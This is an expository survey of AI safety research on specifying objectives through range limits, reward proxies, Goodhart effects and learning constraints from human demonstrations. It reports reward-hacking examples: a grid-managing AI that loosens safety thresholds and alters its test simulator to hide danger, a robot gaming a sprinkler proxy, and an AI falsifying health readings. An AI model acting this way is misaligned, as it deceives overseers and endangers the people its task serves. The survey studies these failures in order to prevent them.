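bits of information about r\*. D measures the gap between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V† and one that does so with probability V̄ + σ̄/2, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.) It grows roughly in line with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. For any one outcome, a capable AI has some chance of being able to bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these chances. Dividing by p accounts for backup plans. If a given outcome is possible in only one environment in a billion, the designer has to identify about a billion safe outcomes to expect one that the AI can reach.

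The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and that what people want is unrelated to what is possible. Marklund and colleagues apply it to an AI that maintains a company's software. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the backup plan might need descriptions of millions or billions of outcomes, which would be far too much data to be practical.

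This estimate may be too high, because the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the rest are worthless, and the AI has to reach a safe one at least half the time. D is then about 2 bits. With p at one in a billion, the minimum is 2 billion bits, or a quarter of a gigabyte, which is a small amount of training data by current standards. The requirement would be prohibitive only if safe outcomes were vastly rarer, for example because many details all have to be right.

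People can also generalize from one outcome to similar ones. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same true reward, and p is now the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping helps much, since similar outcomes are probably possible or impossible together. If they are wrong, grouping could help enormously. When a group has a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, at least one of them is possible 63% of the time, and the designer hardly needs backups.

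Both theorems apply to range limits that the designer writes into the reward in advance. The reward r̂ can equal the task score when every listed variable is in range and a very low number otherwise, which still makes it a fixed function of outcomes. A longer list contains more bits, but only information about r\* counts towards the minimum. A range for the air pressure in Dhaka, for example, adds bits but contains almost no information about what people want.

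Ranges taken from history fit the theorems less well. The theorems assume that r̂ contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the designer's preferences, but the historical record shows conditions that the world can reach and that people have lived through. By pointing to the present world, a designer identifies a state that is both possible and tolerable without having to describe it. This is an advantage over an objective written from scratch. The advantage is limited to the variables on the list, because an outcome can match today's world on all of them and still differ in everything else.

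The theorems also don't cover Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, because it depends on the AI's own probabilities as well as on what happens. They see this as a problem. An AI that can modify itself may have a reason to replace such a goal, and if it changes the part that calculates probabilities, it may also change what the penalty means.

Marklund and colleagues give an example in which the measurements stay good while the danger grows. An AI manages the software of a power grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor crosses a safety threshold. The AI loosens the thresholds, which reduces the number of outages. It also alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests, and neither measurement reveals a problem until a catastrophic blackout occurs.

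A third theorem is more encouraging. Marklund and colleagues have the AI balance r̂ against a penalty for straying from a random choice among the best ignorant policies, instead of letting it pick the best plan outright. A number λ sets how hard it pursues r̂. Their result, which they call Goldilocks' law, is that however little information the designer can provide, there is some r̂ and some λ with which the AI does better than V₀. The only condition is that the policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out to differ in value. Under that condition, even a small hint about which policies are better helps, as long as the AI doesn't follow it to an extreme.

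The theorem guarantees only that a useful combination exists. It doesn't show the designer how to find λ, and the benefit may be tiny. Still, it means a short list can work well with a weak AI even if a much longer one would fail with a strong AI.

### When one omission decides the outcome

LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares losing part of human values to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes to a description of values usually have small effects, but putting a minus sign in front of the whole description produces the worst possible result. Which of these applies to a list depends on how the things people value combine.

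Suppose people value ten things equally, and an AI keeps the listed ones at today's levels while reducing the others to zero. If utility is the sum of ten separate parts, each addition to the list helps equally, so a list of five preserves half of today's utility and a list of nine preserves 90%. If utility is the product of the ten amounts, it stays at zero until all ten are listed. The logarithmic utility in the factory example ranks outcomes exactly as a product does, and its losses looked gradual only because nothing could fall below 1 unit.

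Human values probably include both necessities and things people could lose without losing everything else. Losing every theatre would be sad, but people would still have music and friends, whereas losing breathable air would make everything else worthless. Designers can start with such necessities, which are mostly easy to name and measure, and after that a longer list might make the system steadily safer. But Yudkowsky's examples suggest that consciousness and real novelty are also necessities, and no instrument measures either. A list with thousands of entries could therefore still omit a necessity.

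An omission also differs from a small error. If an objective is within ε of people's true utility for every outcome, maximizing it leaves them at most 2ε below the highest utility they could have had. An objective that leaves out clean air may be that accurate while air quality is normal, but its error grows unnoticed as the air gets worse.

The loss is more gradual if the AI partly shares people's goals. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI that divides its effort among several qualities, only some of which its evaluators measure. Their λ, which is not the λ in Goldilocks' law, sets how much the evaluation drives the AI's behaviour. The AI's own concern for what people want drives the rest. Suppose all the qualities matter equally and each is the square root of the effort spent on it. When λ is 0.5, an unmeasured quality gets a quarter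 as much effort as a measured one. When λ is 0.9, it gets a hundredth as much, and when λ is 1, it gets none.

Wang and Huang also show why a list that is long enough today may become too short as an AI gets more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities, 100 create 5,050 and 1,000 create 500,500. Evaluators who write five checks for each tool would cover at most 91% of these qualities with 10 tools, 10% with 100 and 1% with 1,000. Their model assumes that each check covers one quality, but a good test of the final result can catch faults in many pairs of tools at once. However, such a test requires a way to recognize a good result, which the designers hoped to do without by listing variables.

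## When every valued attribute is on the list

If the designers' list contains every attribute people value, including those that no instrument can measure today, they have a guarantee that holds for any task, however capable the optimizer is.

### The worst state the limits permit

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the amounts of the n attributes under the AI's plan, and let aᵢ be the lower limit on attribute i. Assume that people's utility U never falls when one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Now start from the corner, the state in which every attribute is at its lower limit, and raise the attributes one at a time to the levels in the plan:

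U(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≤ U(x₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≤ … ≤ U(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

No step lowers utility, so the plan can't leave people worse off than they would be at the corner.

In the factory example, suppose all five attributes, including output, have a lower limit of 15 units. With every attribute at its limit, utility is 5 ln 15, or 13.54, compared with 14.98 today. An AI whose task is worthless to people, such as making paperclips, would leave 15 units of each attribute and turn the other 25 units into paperclips. People would lose a quarter of each attribute. Without the limits, the AI would leave 1 unit of each, and utility would be zero.

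Most tasks do less harm than this. In Neth's example where people start with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, an AI that maximizes happiness alone lowers utility from 6 to 4.25. If a single limit keeps beauty at 2.5 or more, the AI can raise happiness only to about 3.84, and utility rises to 6.34 instead of falling.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI searches, so a more capable AI can't get around it. But it guarantees only that the outcome will be no worse than the corner, where every attribute is at the worst edge of its range. It wouldn't rule out the city that an AI ran at the worst edge of 20 ranges. Designers therefore have to judge the corner as a whole, by asking whether people could accept a world in which everything was that low at once.

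### What the guarantee assumes

The proof relies on four assumptions, and each one keeps out a particular failure.

- The list is complete. A missing attribute has no lower limit, so the AI can drain it to its floor.
- Each listed variable is the thing people value, not something that usually accompanies it. Otherwise the AI can keep the variable in range with a close substitute, such as hours spent in company without any friendship.
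- The readings are true. Otherwise the AI can satisfy a limit by changing the reading.
- The attributes don't interact harmfully. Otherwise a state can be worse than the corner even though every attribute is above its lower limit.

An experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues in a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes shows how the second assumption can fail. They used a proxy that put the cost of insulin ahead of patients' health. An AI can choose doses only slightly smaller on average than those of an ordinary treatment policy, and otherwise much like them, yet still push patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. It could therefore stay within a limit on the size of each dose and still harm the patient.

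The third assumption fails in a simpler test from the same paper, where a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. A robot trained on that proxy scored 2.35 on the true goal, while the ordinary policy it was supposed to improve on scored 5.86.

Small measurement errors only weaken the guarantee. If the reading of attribute i is at most eᵢ too high, the true amount is at least aᵢ − eᵢ, and utility can't fall below U(a₁ − e₁, …, aₙ − eₙ). In the factory, errors of up to 2 units lower the guaranteed utility from 13.54 to 12.82. Errors of up to 14 units lower it to zero, which is no better than having no limits. Engineers can measure an instrument's errors in ordinary use, but an AI that gains from draining an attribute will favour plans under which the errors are unusually large.

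The fourth assumption is less innocent than it looks. A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had not justified the assumption that utility always rises with each attribute. Envy is a case where it doesn't. Suppose two people have incomes x and y, each between 15 and 25, and they dislike inequality so much that

U = x + y − 2|x − y|

When both incomes are 15, utility is 30. When one is 25 and the other is 15, utility is only 20, although neither income is below the limit and one is much higher.

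Upper limits help if raising any one attribute is beneficial up to some point and harmful beyond it. The worst permitted state still has every attribute at one end of its range, but designers no longer know which end. With 20 attributes, they would have to consider 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. They could instead add equality to the list as an attribute, but any interaction they overlooked would then be another missing attribute.

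### What the limits prevent people from gaining

If people always want more of an attribute, the guarantee doesn't require an upper limit on it, and setting one can do great harm. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy increased in all countries of the world* (2015) puts national life expectancies in 1800 between about 25 and 40 years. An AI that kept every country within that range would have prevented most of the later gains, since the global average reached 73 years in 2023 (Our World in Data, *Life expectancy*). A range taken from 1950 would also be out of date. Norway had the highest life expectancy that year, at 72.3 years (Our World in Data, *Twice as long*), and by 2019 the global average was higher than that.

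Lower limits can also block improvements, many of which require giving up some of one good thing to get more of another. Families had far more children in 1800 than they do now. A list written then might have set a minimum family size, which would have forbidden a change that most people later chose.

The factory example shows how large this loss can be. Suppose the factory starts with 60 units of forest and 10 of each of the other four attributes, which gives a utility of 13.30. Dividing the 100 units equally among the five attributes would raise utility to 14.98. If a limit keeps the forest at 45 units or more, the best division has 45 units of forest and 13.75 of each other attribute, which gives a utility of 14.29. Even an AI whose only goal was to help people would have to forgo about 40% of the possible gain.

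Tighter limits give a better guarantee but leave the AI less to work with. When the factory starts with 20 units of each attribute, limits at 75% of that level free 25 units for the task, and limits at 95% free 5. Limits at current levels free nothing, so the AI can help only by getting more from the same 100 units.

People could also adjust the limits over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a series of small exchanges can lead to the best feasible state. At each step, the robot trades only between the attribute where a unit of budget helps people most and the one where it helps least, and holds everything else constant. Suppose the factory has 5 units of output and 23.75 of each other attribute. Evening out output and health gives 14.375 of each, which raises utility from 14.28 to 14.83, and further exchanges bring all five attributes towards 20.

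For this result, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell keep their compactness condition and also assume that each extra unit of an attribute is worth no more, and takes no fewer resources to produce, than the one before. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every step. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. The objection applies to any complete list, because the attributes that are hardest to list are often the ones designers can't measure.

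### A terrible objective that passes the test

Designers can realistically hope for a close resemblance to human values. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and three colleagues examine how much safety this provides. In their model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimize the world without any range limits. Human value is a function f that gives each state of the world a number, and the agent's value is another such function, g.

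Their definition of an optimizer is broad. An optimizer starts with a probability for each state of the world and changes these probabilities according to g and a number k, the agent's optimizing power. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, the average of g never falls, and as k grows without limit, the agent becomes practically certain to reach a state with nearly the highest possible g. The Boltzmann optimizer, for example, multiplies the starting probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

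An agent's value function is η-catastrophic if average human value ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. This must hold for every optimizer and every set of starting probabilities that gives each state a nonzero probability. The function is called catastrophic if this holds when η is the lowest value any state can have. The definition is demanding because it excludes objectives that ruin people under some optimizers but not others.

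In a small example, two trains approach a junction where the agent controls two switches. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because then they crash. The agent agrees on the first three ratings but rates the crash 1. The table shows the average human value under a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with all four outcomes equally likely.

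| Optimizing power k | If the agent had human values | With the agent's actual values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Cross and colleagues prove that one mistake is enough for a catastrophe in any finite world where people rate no state as perfect. Twenty switches can be set in more than a million ways, and the researchers would have to check that the agent was right about each one.

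The result is more hopeful if people rate many states as perfect and also distinguish between the others. A catastrophic agent must then be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one more. If 400 of 1,000 states are perfect, it must be wrong about at least 401. People who would be happy with many different futures are therefore much better protected than people who want one in particular. An agent with fewer errors can still do harm, for example if it rates a crash as highly as the perfect states and happens to choose the crash.

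The main theorem concerns a continuous world, which n numbers between 0 and 1 describe. They could be the positions of atoms in a box. The test draws states at random, and the agent passes if the chance that f and g differ by more than α is less than β. The theorem states that a catastrophic g can pass this test however small α and β are. The proof builds one:

1. Find a state b that people give the lowest possible value, 0.
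2. Copy f, but cut off its peaks and fill in its valleys slightly, so that the copy never quite reaches 1 or 0. If the changes are small enough, the copy is within α of f everywhere.
3. Add a thin spike at b that rises to 1. (The proof also adds a thin spike down to 0 somewhere else, because every value function in the model must reach both 0 and 1.)
4. Make the spikes so thin that the chance of a random test state landing in either one is less than β.

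The new function passes the test, and b is the only state where it reaches 1. As the agent's optimizing power grows, nearly all the probability gathers around b.

The spike can be wide and still contain very few of the possible states. In a world with 20 dimensions, a ball around the centre whose radius is a quarter of the world's width contains only about 2 in 100 trillion of all states, so random tests would almost never find a spike of that size.

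A weak optimizer would rarely find it either. Suppose the spike contains one state in 100 trillion and scores 1, and every other state scores 0.9. A Boltzmann optimizer with k = 200 ends up in the spike about 5 times in a million. With k = 400, it is over 2,000 times as likely to end up inside the spike as outside it. An agent could therefore behave well through years of testing and then fail almost every time after its power doubled.

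Testing the worst state itself only partly prevents this. If the test always includes b, and b is the only worst state, the agent has to value b correctly and can't be fully catastrophic. But for any η above 0, however small, some objective still passes the test and brings human value down to η. The spike can move to a state next to b, much as an AI finds the nearest unblocked strategy after a ban.

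A test that limited the error at every state would keep out the worst objectives, but *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a less technical account of the same research, argues that nobody could realistically ensure such a limit. The largest error can change drastically even when the two functions change only in one small region.

### The right attributes at the wrong exchange rates

Cross and colleagues also study tradeoff proxies. Neth mentions one in which someone who doesn't know how much two goods matter adds them together. Human value is U(L₁, …, Lₙ), where each L measures one attribute, and the agent's value is V(L₁, …, Lₙ). Both functions are continuous and rise with every attribute, so the agent wants more of everything people want more of.

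The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the feasible set is bounded (no attribute can grow or shrink without limit), an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier has utility η or less.

In their proof, Cross and colleagues first show that an agent that maximizes a tradeoff proxy always ends up on the frontier, because from any other state it could gain some of one attribute without losing any of another. They then show how to construct, for any state on the frontier, a tradeoff proxy that is highest only at that state. The worst state on the frontier is therefore the worst that a tradeoff proxy can lead to.

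*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* gives the example of an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, cares about the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are, and has accurate data on both. It can buy better ingredients and serve fewer but more satisfying meals, or buy cheaper ones and serve more meals that people enjoy less. Every point along this tradeoff is the best one for some tradeoff proxy, including the point where the agent gives up customer satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible. The paper acknowledges that two attributes are far from a full account of human values, since such an agent might also fund a robbery of a wealthier restaurant.

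The factory example shows how much harm wrong exchange rates can do. Suppose the AI maximizes a weighted sum of the logarithms of all five attributes, with a weight of 0.96 for output and 0.01 for each of the others. It then assigns 96 units to output and 1 to each of the others. An AI that maximizes only output and has no limits makes the same division, so including the other four attributes in the sum doesn't help people.

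A tradeoff proxy rules out pure waste. The worst state in the factory has 1 unit of each attribute, and no tradeoff proxy leads there, because the AI could always do better by using the other 95 units. Cross and colleagues show that a tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible set has an unusual shape, such as a rhombus with one of its points on the frontier and no state worse than that point in every respect.

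### Adding range limits to the theorems

These theorems concern agents that maximize over all feasible states, and range limits shrink that set. The theorem on tradeoff proxies requires only that the set be bounded, so it still applies under the limits. The worst result is then the worst state on the smaller set's frontier. The table compares the worst cases in the factory when every attribute, including output, has the same limits and can't fall below 1 unit.

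| AI's objective | Limits on each attribute | Worst division of the 100 units | Utility | Equal shares that would be as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | None | 1 for each attribute, 95 for something worthless | 0 | 1 |
| A tradeoff proxy | None | 96, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.56 | 2.5 |
| Anything | At least 15 | 15 for each attribute, 25 for something worthless | 13.54 | 15 |
| A tradeoff proxy | At least 15 | 40, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 14.52 | 18.3 |
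| A tradeoff proxy | From 15 to 25 | 25, 25, 20, 15, 15 | 14.85 | 19.5 |

Lower limits on the exact attributes prevent most of the harm, even if the objective is worthless. A tradeoff proxy without limits is much worse for people than a worthless objective with limits. This supports the original hope that range limits would spare designers from weighing one attribute against another.

*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* also suggests treating each person's values as one attribute. On the Pareto frontier, one person can then gain only if another loses, and an AI that cares about everybody could still sacrifice one person almost completely. A minimum for each person's attribute would prevent this.

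With exact limits, even a spike in the objective can't do much harm. The AI may go to the worst state the limits permit, but the corner guarantee still holds there. The guarantee no longer holds if the listed variables only approximate what people value, because a listed variable can have a spike too. It might match what people value almost everywhere and still give a normal reading in a terrible state.

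An erroneous spike in the objective attracts the AI to the terrible state. A false reading only fails to keep the AI out, but the AI will often have another reason to go there, because depleting the real attribute frees resources for the task.

Laidlaw and colleagues briefly criticize training under constraints, arguing that it only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. The factory example suggests that this shift can be worthwhile when the constraints are on the valued attributes themselves. When they are on proxies, designers still have to make sure the proxies stay accurate in untested states.

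### How likely these objectives are

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives can pass their tests, but they don't prove that training is likely to produce one. They call the spike function unnatural and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strong test to be well aligned with people.

To estimate the danger, researchers would need to know how likely training is to produce each objective. They could assume that training tends to produce simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the programming language used to describe it. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* reports that the choice of language can make a catastrophe as likely or as unlikely as one wants. A useful estimate would therefore have to start from the functions that a real training method tends to produce.

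Another approach looks at how often large errors occur. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* takes its name from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper treats a plan's proxy score as its true value plus an independent error. If true value and error follow bell curves with an average of zero and the same spread, a plan's true value is on average half its score, so choosing higher scores keeps helping. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and the chosen plans are little better than average.

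That outcome is much milder than the one in the spike theorem. According to a reply in the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, optimizing the proxy under its assumptions doesn't drive true value down without limit. "Catastrophic" there only means losing the benefit of optimization.

Optimization can make things worse than average only if large errors occur mainly in bad states, so the error can't be independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when neither true value nor error has a heavy tail. They also give an example in which only the error has a heavy tail and over-optimization occurs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimization as useful while true value has the heavier tail, then useless as the error's tail grows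 heavier, and finally harmful.

A list of range limits might well have the harmful kind of error. If an AI falsifies a health reading to spend less on health, the reading is most wrong when people are most ill. But this argument is about capable planners with a reason to falsify readings, and it doesn't show how often training produces them.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a more ordinary mistake that can also have severe results. People value some things for their own sake and others as means to them. If an objective gives even a small reward for the means, a capable agent may collect that reward forever and never pursue the end. Suppose a holiday is worth 100 points, but people have to save for 100 days to afford one. Arranging holidays then earns an agent an average of 1 point a day. If its objective also gives 5 points for every day on which savings are high,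 the agent does five times better by never spending them.

This mistake is easy to make when listing human values. Many people asked what they value will mention money or a steady job, which they want largely for what these make possible. An upper limit on savings would stop the agent from accumulating money indefinitely, but a lower limit at today's level would forbid it to spend any savings on a holiday.

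## Learning the list from people

Designers can only list what comes to mind, and people seldom think of things that have always gone well. A system that watches people or asks them questions might find the variables the designers left out.

Armstrong gives the example of an AI told only to drive someone to the airport as fast as possible. Besides this stated objective, there are unstated ones, such as staying under a maximum speed, accelerating gently, obeying traffic rules and keeping the passenger alive. In ordinary life, people can leave such objectives unstated without harm, because they either go along with stated ones, as being healthy usually goes along with having a heartbeat, or hardly change at all. Strong optimization can break these correlations and change objectives that were otherwise stable, so Armstrong wanted an AI that could work out the unstated objectives from what people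 do.

### What drivers' trips reveal

The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers objectives from behaviour. Someone first supplies a set of features, which are measurable properties of a trip such as its length in minutes or the time spent speeding. The algorithm assumes that a driver scores each trip by a weighted sum of its features,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

where φᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is how much the driver cares about it. It then looks for the weights that best explain the trips. People make mistakes, so a common version assumes that they choose better trips more often but not always. Given two routes A and B, the driver takes A with probability

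1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

The algorithm uses only the difference between the two scores. If drivers usually prefer a lawful 40-minute route to a 30-minute route that requires speeding, the algorithm can infer that they would give up more than ten minutes to avoid speeding. But the passenger survives on both routes, so survival drops out of R(B) − R(A), and a weight of zero on survival fits the choices as well as a weight of a million. Armstrong points out that the system could learn about survival only from fatal crashes, or from trips on which a driver slowed down to avoid one.

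The method can also infer objectives that nobody has. Every successful trip adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, so a system trained only on successful trips might infer that drivers want more of it. Armstrong proposes including bad trips, which also produce carbon dioxide, so that emissions no longer distinguish good trips from bad ones. The system must treat these trips as bad but not as the worst possible, since a driver who makes a mistake isn't trying to kill the passenger.

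Variables that never change are harder to deal with. The system could ask people about them, but Armstrong expected this to work only for something simple like a heartbeat, not for something as complicated as wellbeing. He preferred examples from very different environments, including imaginary ones. Many versions of the algorithm favour explanations in which most weights are zero, but he wanted it to lean towards a long list because he thought designers were much more likely to have forgotten an important preference than an important bias.

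### An intact vase as evidence

The present state of the world contains information that a record of trips lacks. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that arrives in a room where Alice has been living. An unbroken vase stands in the middle of the floor. Suppose that if Alice didn't care about vases, she would have a one in ten chance of knocking it over each day. The vase would then have about a 4% chance of lasting 30 days and about a 0.003% chance of lasting 100 days. So the intact vase is good evidence that Alice has been careful.

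Their algorithm applies this reasoning to every feature at once:

1. Guess the weights θ that Alice gives to the features.
2. Consider all the histories of a given length that could have ended in the present state s₀, and work out how probable each one is if Alice acts on those weights.
3. Add up these probabilities to get p(s₀ | θ), the chance of finding the room as it is.
4. Adjust θ to raise that chance, and repeat.

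The robot then maximizes a sum of Alice's inferred reward and its own task reward. The inferred weights may be wrong even though they explain the state of the room well.

Shah and colleagues compared this robot with one that was penalized for any change in the features, which amounts to holding each feature to a range of almost no width. Both went around the vase. In a second room, a toy train ran around a track, and the penalized robot immediately broke the train to keep its position from changing. The learning robot left the train alone, since it could infer nothing about what Alice wanted from the train's position. In another test, the train needed batteries, and one of the two spares was already gone. The learning robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the last battery, although its task was only to reach a door. The other robot was penalized for using up a battery,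 so it let the train stop.

The learning robot walked through the vase when it stood on the robot's route but far from any route Alice would have taken, because an intact vase was then just as likely whether or not she cared about it. Shah and colleagues note that people need oxygen in the atmosphere, but no human effort keeps it there, so the algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it. They expect this limitation to matter little for household robots and possibly a great deal for more capable systems. Because the method detects only what people work to maintain, it misses what nature has always provided, which designers are also likely to forget.

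### Lava on the map

Another method learns from the designer's incomplete objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass, without thinking that the robot might meet lava. The paper suggests that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what she wants, not as its definition. She chose that reward because it gives good results in the places she had in mind, and many other rewards would have given the same results there.

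Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those places. The probability that the designer's true weights are w is then proportional to

P(w) · e^(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the probability before seeing the reward, β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that would make any behaviour look good in the places she had in mind. Those places contain no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect Z(w) or w·φ̃, and the reward gives the robot no information about that weight.

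The robot makes use of this ignorance by drawing a sample of plausible weights and picking the plan that does best under the least favourable of them. Suppose the sampled weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximized expected reward would cross the lava to save a step. The cautious robot counts each square of lava as −10 and takes the longer way round.

In the most realistic tests, the robot received 50 raw measurements of each square, with no feature for lava. The designer's reward was a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. A robot that took this formula literally entered lava much more often than the cautious one. The cautious robot could avoid lava, which nobody had named as a danger, because its raw measurements differed from those of familiar terrain. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or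 target, which removed much of that difference.

This caution doesn't guarantee safety, and it also keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. Such a sum might not exist if the robot recorded each terrain only as a mixture of red, green and blue.

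### A safe region drawn around past behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents the formal method closest to the range-limit proposal. Several drivers have different goals but obey the same limits, and the system knows neither the goals nor the limits. Each limit caps the average of some weighted sum of the features. The algorithm treats each driver's average features as a point and takes the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The AI may pursue any new task as long as its average features stay inside the hull.

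This is safe because if a cost is at or below its threshold for every driver, any weighted average of the drivers' costs is too. The hull is also the largest region with this guarantee, because for any behaviour outside it, some set of limits would fit all the drivers and still forbid that behaviour.

A hull is stricter than a list of ranges. Suppose one driver averages 50 km/h and stays 30 metres behind the car in front, while another averages 30 km/h and stays 10 metres behind. Separate ranges for speed and distance would permit 50 km/h at 10 metres, which neither driver has shown to be safe. The hull permits only mixtures of the two drivers' averages, such as 40 km/h at 20 metres.

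The hull, which contains only weighted averages of the demonstrations, would also have stopped the AI that ran a city at the worst edge of 20 ranges. Suppose that each day of the past century is a demonstration, and that the 20 variables are independent and equally spread. On the worst day, the sum of the readings was probably about four standard deviations below its average, and no weighted average of days can have a lower sum than that. Putting every variable at the edge of its worst 5% would put the sum more than seven standard deviations below average. The hull also excludes the state with every variable at about its worst tenth, which the joint limit on distance allowed. The AI could lower all 20 together only to about their worst fifth.

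The hull protects people less if the variables tend to fall together. The guarantee assumes that every demonstration is safe, so someone has to exclude wars and famines from the demonstrations.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method at a simulated road junction. The AI learned its limits from cars turning left or right, then had to drive straight on or cope with more aggressive traffic. Whenever it found a plan inside the hull, that plan was safe. A rival method used inverse reinforcement learning and turned the limits into a penalty. Its cars usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. They broke more rules on the new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

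With few demonstrations, the hull was small, and the AI sometimes found no permitted plan and stopped before the junction. It drove well after about 200 demonstrations. A longer list of variables could require far more. A region defined by 20 ranges has about a million corners, and by the paper's formula, about 170 million demonstrations would be enough to be 90% sure that the hull contains the best safe plan. This figure assumes that every demonstrator drives perfectly, but it is an upper bound, so fewer may be enough.

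*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) reports that the hull was unsuitable for its test environments and uses a decision tree instead. Such a tree typically splits the data on one variable at a time, which again produces something much like a list of ranges. The list is easy to read, but it uses only the most informative variables and may leave out a valued variable that never changed in the demonstrations.

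### Finding features that nobody supplied

These methods all use only the features or measurements they are given. If the distance to cyclists isn't a feature, a car can drive dangerously close to them without leaving the hull. Researchers studying household robots have recently tried to find such gaps, but much of their work looks for features that people demonstrated poorly rather than features missing from the list.

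In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people guide a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a table. If a person pays attention to a feature, its value should be similar in every demonstration. If the cup passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the person either doesn't care about the laptop or was busy keeping the cup upright. The robot compares the variation with that of simulated people who attend to the feature or ignore it, then asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

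In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such a request improved the robot's performance slightly, while demonstrations without guidance made it slightly worse. Much of this difference came from telling the algorithm which feature the new demonstrations were about. When Merker and colleagues analysed all the demonstrations as if people had attended to that feature, the differences were no longer statistically significant. People also became less consistent about features the robot hadn't mentioned.

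A later version asks people to choose between two movements instead of guiding the arm. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports that, in simulations, focusing on the doubtful features improved performance by 13% after five questions, compared with a standard way of choosing questions. When the robot also told people to consider only one doubtful feature, its performance rose at first and then declined, because their answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others.

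Both versions start from a given set of candidate features. To remove irrelevant ones, the first version asks the large language model GPT-5.2 about each feature. The model must keep a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and reject it when in doubt. This makes sense for a coffee cup, because unnecessary questions waste people's time. For a list of safety limits, the default should be reversed, because the test could reject a variable that rarely matters but is a matter of life and death when it does. *Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model to mark which parts of a scene are relevant. That helps with coincidences like the carbon dioxide, but it can only shorten a list.

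Other methods do add features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which a robot checks how well its existing features explain a person's correction. A poor fit suggests that a feature is missing. In a related method, the person teaches a new feature by moving the robot's arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak, for example from above a laptop to a spot beside it. In the 2026 paper's method, the person moves the laptop instead. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the laptop can explain the change.

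These corrections depend on a person noticing the problem, so they work for a laptop in danger of getting wet but not for slow or hidden harm. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts earlier, with a guided procedure that helps people derive the outcomes they care about from a description of the task. People can still leave out outcomes the procedure doesn't bring to mind.

### What language models add

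Language models can fill many of these gaps because they learn from what people write as well as from what people do. Drivers' trips may include no fatal crashes, but people have written a great deal about such crashes, and they have also written about lava and oxygen. A current model asked what matters on the way to the airport will give a long list with the passenger's safety near the top.

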